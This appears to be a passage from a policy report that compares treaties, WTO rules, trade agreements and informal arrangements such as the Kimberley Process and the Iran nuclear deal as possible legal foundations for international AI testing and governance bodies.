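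Article 2.4 doesn't oblige any country to regulate, so a government with no testing law could ignore the standard. If it made testing compulsory, it would have to use the standard as the starting point for its law. The agreement covers only goods, so it would apply to a robot but probably not to an online chatbot. Under the services agreement, panels need only take account of international standards when they review certain national rules, such as licensing requirements and technical standards.

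Governments already discuss AI rules in the WTO committee that oversees the agreement on technical barriers to trade. The committee discussed the EU's AI Act from March 2022 to June 2023, including whether regulators could demand access to source code. By the time of the WTO staff report, members had notified the WTO of about 56,000 measures of all kinds. They had raised concerns about some 830 of them, and only 11 had led to rulings.

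### Conflict diamonds and the Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo sold rough diamonds to pay for their wars. African producer countries, the diamond industry and campaign groups began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. Governments adopted a certification scheme in November 2002 and started it in January 2003. Its founding text is political and mostly describes what participants "should" do.

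The legal force comes from each participant's own laws:

1. The exporting country controls diamonds from the mine onward, seals each parcel and issues an official certificate.
2. The importing country checks the seal and the certificate.
3. Both countries refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants.
4. Governments share trade statistics and receive review visits from other participants.

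The EU passed its regulation in December 2002, and Britain kept it as domestic law after Brexit, according to their notifications to the WTO (WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)* and WTO's *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)*).

Refusing to trade diamonds with non-participants looked like a breach of the GATT, so eleven governments asked for a waiver, a decision by which WTO members suspend a rule for a particular purpose. The members granted it in May 2003 and backdated it to January. They have since renewed it, and another request for an extension was on the agenda in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024). Some lawyers thought that the GATT's exceptions already covered the ban, but with the waiver, governments did not have to test that argument before a panel.

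Nearly every country that matters to the diamond trade has joined the scheme. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $26 million in 2001 to about $140 million in 2005, which suggests that dealers smuggled less. Peace must have helped too, but the scheme did not end the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which were over in 2002, before it began.

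Exclusion has been less effective against smugglers. Kimberley Process participants suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, after rebels seized the capital. UN experts estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the country by late 2014. Participants readmitted it in 2024, after what GJEPC's *WDC Drives Digitisation in the Kimberley Process* (2024) calls an 11-year embargo.

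The scheme covers only diamonds that finance rebels against legitimate governments, not abuses by state forces, as IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* explains. In 2008 soldiers killed about 200 people while taking control of diamond fields in Zimbabwe, and the scheme later allowed exports from those fields to resume. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped start the scheme, left it in 2011.

Kimberley Process participants can change the definition of conflict diamonds only by consensus. In 2024 Russia used that rule to block discussion of its war in Ukraine, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). A proposal to broaden the definition failed in 2025, for the third year in a row according to The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025). The latest meeting, in New Delhi, also ended without agreement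 on 4 December 2026 (IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*). By then the G7 countries had restricted Russian diamonds through their own laws.

An AI coalition would find a WTO waiver much harder to get than the conflict-diamond scheme did. WTO rules allow three quarters of members to approve a waiver, but in practice members decide by consensus. Few members had an interest in defending rebel diamonds, while China or the United States would object to a waiver that let others shut out its AI industry. Members have also struggled to agree on other issues, and their March 2026 conference ended without agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

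### The Montreal Protocol put its trade limits in a treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, also restricts trade with outsiders. Under Article 4, its parties had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties in 1990. They later had to stop exporting these chemicals to non-parties and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

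A party to the Montreal Protocol that kept up restricted trade with outsiders would have breached a legal duty to the other parties. A Kimberley Process participant that did so would break only a political commitment and perhaps its own law. But even a treaty cannot take away the trade rights of countries that have not joined it. The protocol's negotiators consulted a GATT lawyer, who thought GATT's general exceptions could justify the restrictions. No outsider brought a case to test this, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

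The parties also considered restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals during manufacturing. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on products designed with uncertified AI would run into the same problem.

### AI duties in trade agreements

Governments could also put AI rules in a trade agreement. A binding trade agreement is still a treaty in international law, but it would let them use an existing negotiation and offer market access in return for a testing law.

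So far the AI clauses are weak. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promise to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. That is a legal duty, but a government would breach it only by doing almost nothing.

Other digital clauses could restrict testing. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still demand it for a specific investigation or examination. A general requirement to hand over a model's code might breach the agreement, but a test that only puts questions to the model would not.

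A newer agreement on electronic commerce, which 91 WTO members were negotiating in mid-2024, leaves out source code. Its signatories plan to apply it provisionally outside the WTO's formal framework, according to IDOS's *After Yaoundé*.

The reciprocal trade agreements that the Trump administration began signing in October 2025 have much stronger technology clauses. Under the agreement with Malaysia, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia also promised to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American controls. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day as Malaysia, and other countries, including Argentina and Indonesia, signed reciprocal agreements in early 2026.

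If the United States banned uncertified AI, the import clause could oblige Malaysia to do the same. The clause would not require the United States to test its own models. It also would not protect Malaysia from a WTO complaint, because two countries cannot waive a third country's rights. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling has also put the bargain in doubt, because it struck down the tariffs from which the United States had offered Malaysia relief.

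### What is a WTO ruling worth now?

A panel's ruling becomes binding once the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. The Appellate Body now has no members and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

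On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States refused again, arguing that the body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States has also used the deadlock by appealing a ruling against its clean energy tax credits in February to the body it keeps from functioning (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The EU had also appealed to the Appellate Body in November 2025, after losing a steel case to Indonesia, according to Third World Network.

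About 60 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. They needed no new treaty, because WTO rules already allow two members to choose arbitration. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, their ministers call the arrangement a "binding dispute settlement system". The United States has not joined. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the WTO's Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

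A final ruling requires the loser to change its measure but not to pay for past losses. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that the EU got that permission in its dispute with the United States over duties on Spanish olives. Antigua won the same right in the gambling case but has never used it, partly because a small island can do little damage to the American economy.

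### A ban on uncertified chatbots, from complaint to result

Suppose that in 2028 the EU bans online AI services from developers based in countries without a certificate, including China. A Chinese developer whose model passed testing at an accredited laboratory in Europe still loses its European customers, and China complains to the WTO.

1. **Talks.** The two sides have 60 days to settle. China then asks for a panel. The EU can block the first request, as the United States did to Brazil in November 2026, but not the second.
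2. **Classification.** China argues that a chatbot is a computer service, a sector in which the EU has promised access. The EU replies that nobody had chatbots in mind when it made that promise in the 1990s. This argument is weak. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online, although China said that it had meant only physical recordings.
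3. **Breach.** The EU admits services from certified countries and refuses similar ones from China, which is unequal treatment. The ban is also a quota of zero, like the American ban on online gambling.
4. **General exceptions.** The EU argues that the ban is necessary to protect life and public order. The panel probably accepts the aim, but asks why the EU refuses a model that passed its own laboratory's test. The services agreement also requires a member that recognises some countries' certificates to give others a fair chance to show that theirs are equivalent. If the EU gave China no such chance, it would probably lose.
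5. **Security.** The EU points to the danger of foreign AI. Without a war or a comparable crisis between the two, this defence probably fails.
6. **Appeal.** Both governments belong to the interim arrangement, so arbitrators hear any appeal and their decision is final.

The EU could then keep the ban but revise it, as the United States did with its ban on shrimp imports. It could admit individually tested models, accept foreign laws that work as well as its own, and give reasons for each refusal. The revised ban would have a good chance of surviving a second complaint.

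If the United States had imposed the original ban, the first five steps would be much the same, although it would probably rely on national security from the start. After losing, it could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the case would stop there. China could still retaliate, but without the WTO's permission. The United States could therefore keep the same ban that the EU would probably have to change.

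## Do arrangements without a treaty last, and what can they not do?

If no court can finish a case against a powerful state, how much a treaty adds to an informal arrangement depends on whether treaties last longer and work better than other agreements. Researchers have measured how long American agreements stay in force and whether treaties achieve their aims, but both sets of data leave out political commitments. The fullest evidence on those comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

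### How long American agreements stay in force

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that Article II treaties, which need the Senate's two-thirds vote, last longer than executive agreements.

The data come from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements that bind the United States. In the working-paper version, Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements through the lists from 1982 to 2012 and recorded when each one disappeared. Nyarko then estimated the risk that an agreement still in force would end in a given year, with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. The model accounted for the agreement's subject, the partner country, the president who signed it and that president's support in the Senate.

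A typical agreement had an estimated 15% chance of ending within the period if it was an Article II treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. "Typical" here means a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, because those were the most common values in the data. Nyarko explains the gap by saying that a Senate vote is hard to win, so presidents seek one mainly for promises they expect the country to keep. The evidence for this is thin. Article II treaties had a 73% lower risk of ending than executive agreements when the president had little support in the Senate, and a 69% lower risk when support was stronger. Nyarko calls that result preliminary.

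The political scientist Barbara Koremenos objects that many agreements end because governments designed them to. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas for a limited term because the exporters would never have accepted permanent ones. Governments renegotiated the quotas three times over the next two decades, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a breakdown, although the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects that were hard to predict.

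Neither study shows how much of Nyarko's gap comes from planned expiry. Presidents also choose which agreements to send to the Senate, so the vote itself may not be why those agreements last. But the objection about planned expiry is especially strong for AI, which changes so fast that governments might take a three-year agreement more seriously than a permanent one.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

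An agreement can stay in force for decades without changing anything. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis of the quantitative research on what treaties accomplish, covering 53 of them. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 relevant studies and combined the results of the 82 that gave enough detail, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

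The researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some treaties may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

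Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups seemed to do better. Effects were also larger just after signature than after ratification or entry into force, so Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the later legal steps do.

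That last finding favours starting without a treaty, since governments can also negotiate and sign a political commitment in a small group. The result on oversight and transparency counts against an AI body that would only review its members and publish grades. But the synthesis covered only treaties, so it cannot show whether the same promises would have worked better or worse in another form. The evidence on security treaties is also weak, because researchers cannot easily count the wars or weapons that a treaty prevented.

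Whether AI rules would work like trade rules depends on what governments promise. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, in which members exchange benefits and can enforce the bargain against each other, with disarmament, in which one state acting alone can endanger all the others. According to the paper, this danger is why disarmament treaties include independent inspection. An agreement to share chips with countries that test their models would resemble trade, while an agreement to slow frontier development would be closer to disarmament.

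### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, admit more inspectors and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. The others agreed to lift sanctions.

The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment. When a congressman asked why the text had no signatures, the State Department replied in a letter that it was not a treaty, an executive agreement or even "a signed document". In the letter, quoted in Weybrecht (2015), *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, the department argued that the deal's success would depend on verification and the threat of renewed sanctions. President Obama could carry out the American side without Congress because existing statutes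 let him waive the sanctions. Weybrecht pointed out that a later president could use the same statutes to bring them back.

The negotiators surrounded this political core with several other instruments:

| Part of the arrangement | Legal form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief | Political commitment | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
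| Relief from American sanctions | Presidential waivers under US statutes | President Trump ended them in 2018 |
| Relief from UN sanctions | Binding Security Council resolution | Lasted until September 2025 |
| Basic inspections | Treaty between Iran and the IAEA | Still binding in autumn 2025, but Iran was not fully cooperating |
| Wider inspections | A further IAEA agreement that Iran applied voluntarily | Iran stopped applying it in 2021 |

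The UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 2231 six days after the deal. It used Article 41 of the UN Charter to end its earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. It decided that all states "shall comply" with certain remaining restrictions, but only "called upon" them to comply with others, including one on Iran's ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2017) noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the resolution also made parts of the deal itself binding. Weybrecht thought that it neither did so nor obliged the United States to lift its own sanctions.

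Resolution 2231 included a "snapback" procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran. If a participant in the nuclear deal reported "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to pass a new resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. Otherwise, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could veto the new resolution, but Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions because it didn't require a vote.

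The deal worked quickly. By January 2016 Iran had removed the centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

Iran had no legal claim under the nuclear deal, so it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. In October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. Iran had therefore obtained a hearing that it could not get under the nuclear deal, but it did not keep the sanctions relief.

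Two years later the Trump administration tried to use the snapback. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement" and kept its rights under the resolution, which named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the argument, and the sanctions did not return.

France, Germany and Britain succeeded in triggering the snapback of UN sanctions in late August 2025, after Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, according to Mishra (2025). A week later the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. At that meeting Britain told all UN members that they were obliged to apply the sanctions, while Russia's representative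 said that "there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions took effect on 28 September. Russia can decline to apply them and veto any penalty for doing so.

Iran also suspended its cooperation with IAEA inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the strikes, it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that Iran agreed on 9 September to resume cooperation, but said after the sanctions vote that it would suspend that agreement too. Davenport adds that Iran still had a legal duty to accept inspections as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A purely political arrangement would not have given the IAEA that legal claim.

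### Treaties end too

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had sent inspectors to the other's bases. The treaty had no end date. In February 2019, after years of accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile, the United States gave the required six months' notice and left in August. The president did not ask the Senate to approve the withdrawal. President George W. Bush had left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in the same way.

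Even if the Senate had approved the Iran deal as a treaty, President Trump could still have left it if it had an ordinary withdrawal clause. Senate approval would also have been almost impossible to get, since most senators opposed the deal.

The missile treaty lasted 31 years, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three. Legal form is only one possible reason for the difference, since both superpowers wanted the missiles gone in 1987, whereas much of Congress opposed the Iran deal from the start. But the treaty did affect how it ended. The United States had to give notice and state its reasons, and because both sides had agreed on a precise definition of a banned missile, other governments had a standard for judging the accusation that Russia had broken the treaty.

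### Inspection and other weak points

Non-treaty instruments are poor at providing four things. The country concerned can sometimes fill the gap with a statute, a bilateral agreement or one-off consent.

| What the AI body needs | Statute in the host country | Bilateral agreement | Consent case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on foreign soil | Works until the legislature repeals it | Works, if the country will sign | Works until the country has something to hide |
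| Protection of inspectors and secrets | Good inside that country | Good between the two countries | Weak, unless officials settle it before the visit |
| Compulsory dispute settlement | For companies, but rarely for foreign governments | Yes, with an arbitration clause | Unlikely once a dispute has begun |
| Duties on the strongest member | Yes, until it changes its own law | Yes, but only toward its partner | No |

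A binding bilateral agreement is itself a treaty, so governments that use one have replaced a large treaty with a small one.

#### Entering another country

A state may not exercise official power on another's territory without permission. The predecessor of the International Court of Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and it applies to inspectors as well as police officers. Permission can be political, as it was when American officers inspected the Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987. The legal difference between political permission and a treaty obligation matters when a government changes its mind. North Korea invited IAEA inspectors back in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of its main reactor, then expelled them in April 2009.

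An international body can do a lot before it has its full legal powers. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but the countries that signed it set up a preparatory commission by resolution. The commission runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. It cannot carry out the treaty's on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Without a treaty, an AI body could likewise collect data that governments agree to share, but it could not insist on entering a data centre.

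Many of the sites that matter for AI are private property in the United States, where the Constitution limits searches. A treaty alone would not settle this. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that allows officials to get a warrant if a company refuses an inspection. The same law lets the president turn down an inspection that might threaten national security. Congress would probably want a similar exception for AI, and some of the most important data centres might fall under it.

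#### Protecting people and secrets

A host may not respect an inspector's immunity. In October 2019 Iran briefly stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving the country and took her travel documents, after claiming that she had set off an explosives detector. The agency called this unacceptable. Immunity did not prevent the incident, but an inspector without it would also have had to rely entirely on the host's goodwill afterwards.

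Secrets are hard to protect because inspectors take home what they learn. The United States has bilateral agreements with dozens of countries on protecting classified military information. Similar agreements could let allied AI institutes share test results. They would be much harder to reach with China, because each government would have to trust the other to punish its own officials for leaking.

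#### Settling disputes

International courts and arbitrators can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent, and a political commitment creates no legal duty for them to apply. Governments can agree to arbitrate after a dispute starts, but a government that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

Contracts can make some obligations enforceable without a new treaty. If a Swiss foundation tested AI models under contracts with developers, the parties could agree to settle disputes by private arbitration. Courts in about 170 countries would normally enforce the arbitrators' decisions under the 1958 New York Convention. The arbitrators could decide whether a developer had to open its records, but not whether a government had to stop a model's release.

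#### Duties on the strongest member

Foreign statutes and membership conditions, like export controls, give other governments no legal claim against the United States. A treaty would give them one, though they probably couldn't enforce it.

### The best case for a treaty

The case for a treaty is strongest if governments want to limit how powerful AI systems can become. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Governments would have to put all but small clusters of advanced chips in monitored facilities, and inspectors would look for secret ones.

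Informal arrangements are bad at providing what such a plan needs. Each government would want a legal right to inspect its rivals and advance notice if they planned to withdraw. Legislators would be reluctant to restrict their own companies without a firm promise from other governments.

A treaty can also make leaving more orderly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how a cap on computing power might end, assuming that China and the NATO countries have signed and some weaker states have not. The earlier agreements in Finke's survey, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, mainly dealt with a single country that wanted to leave. None set out conditions under which the whole agreement would end.

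Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. One condition might be that experts agree that methods for controlling advanced AI are effective. A fixed date alone would be easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race and could lobby against renewal. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This would let the parties leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began to catch up.

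The short notice also makes the treaty weaker, because a party that wanted to race could leave almost as quickly as it could abandon a political commitment, and the others would have four months to react. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because no other party could shut down their chips. Even on this account, a treaty helps more by setting clear terms and making exit public than by compelling compliance.

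Supporters of a less drastic treaty often suggest a framework convention with later protocols, as Jianyun Huang did for WAICO. Parties to the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention, for example, adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the convention also helped Uruguay defend its tobacco rules in a legal challenge. A country might use an AI convention in the same way if a foreign company challenged its AI testing law. But the paper warns that treaty negotiations are costly and can fail or end in an ineffective text. The six years the tobacco protocol took to enter into force would also be a very long time in AI.

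The danger of safe havens is another argument for a treaty that every country joins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about companies that sell made-to-order DNA, which a criminal could use to build a virus. If one country does not require these companies to screen orders, dangerous customers can buy there. The paper calls treaties the strongest tool, but adds that governments could in principle rely on the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 instead of a new treaty. The major powers have no existing treaty that fits AI as closely.

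### The best case for starting without one

Governments can set up an informal body while they still disagree about the final rules. The Financial Action Task Force wrote its first standard in nine months, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can revise their lists without parliamentary ratification. An early AI body could also find out which tests work before anyone writes them into a treaty. A treaty that required the wrong test could be worse than none, because companies would work on passing that test.

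Some informal arrangements later led to treaties, whose negotiators could build on a system already in use. The World Anti-Doping Agency began in 1999 as a Swiss foundation, and its code on drugs in sport bound sports organisations through their own rules. Many governments could not legally bind themselves to a private foundation's code, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention that commits them to the code's principles. The convention took effect in 2007. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary scheme under which exporters of certain dangerous chemicals needed the importing country's consent. States turned the scheme into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998.

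GATT is a mixed example. Twenty-three countries negotiated it in 1947 as a temporary measure until a new International Trade Organization could take over. Some of them began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948, under a protocol that let them keep many existing laws that conflicted with it. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and the provisional agreement governed much of world trade for 47 years, with a borrowed secretariat, until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

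GATT is therefore a precedent for starting before every institution is ready, but it doesn't show that governments can do without a treaty. Both the agreement and the protocol were legally binding. The United States joined by executive agreement, which avoided only the Senate's two-thirds vote. The arrangement also had a serious weakness, because a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Members took decades to remove that veto, and they needed the WTO treaty to do it.

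Other informal bodies have never become treaty organisations. The OSCE still lacks a charter after three decades, and FATF's members have deliberately avoided legal duties. An AI body might also remain informal, particularly if its strongest members liked having influence without obligations. Founders who want a treaty later could set a date for reviewing the body's legal form, though a political commitment to a review would not oblige anyone to agree to the result.

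### The countries left outside

Small groups move faster because they leave most countries out. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may still have to follow them or lose access to chips and markets. Many governments already follow FATF's standard without having helped write it.

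Informal pressure bypasses the protection that treaty law gives to states outside a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A country can refuse to sign, or sign with reservations if the text allows them. When a few suppliers make testing a condition for buying chips, a country without a chip industry has no comparable way to limit what it accepts, and its parliament may end up passing a law that foreign officials drafted.

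Defenders of a small group reply that these countries have little say over AI today either. No foreign government had a right to a hearing before the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so a group with an appeal procedure would be an improvement. They add that waiting for a universal treaty would leave the risks in place, and that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would also harm countries outside the group.

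A treaty does not guarantee equality either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other parties to have them, yet almost every state has joined it. Treaty members can also put pressure on outsiders, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

The reply is convincing for urgent rules about testing and incident reports, which place little burden on most countries. It is weaker for decisions about who may buy chips or develop advanced models, because those could lock in the economic order for years. An informal body could reserve seats for countries without frontier developers, as proposed for the International AI Organization. But founders who create those seats by resolution can also remove them that way, whereas removing a seat guaranteed by treaty would usually require a formal amendment.
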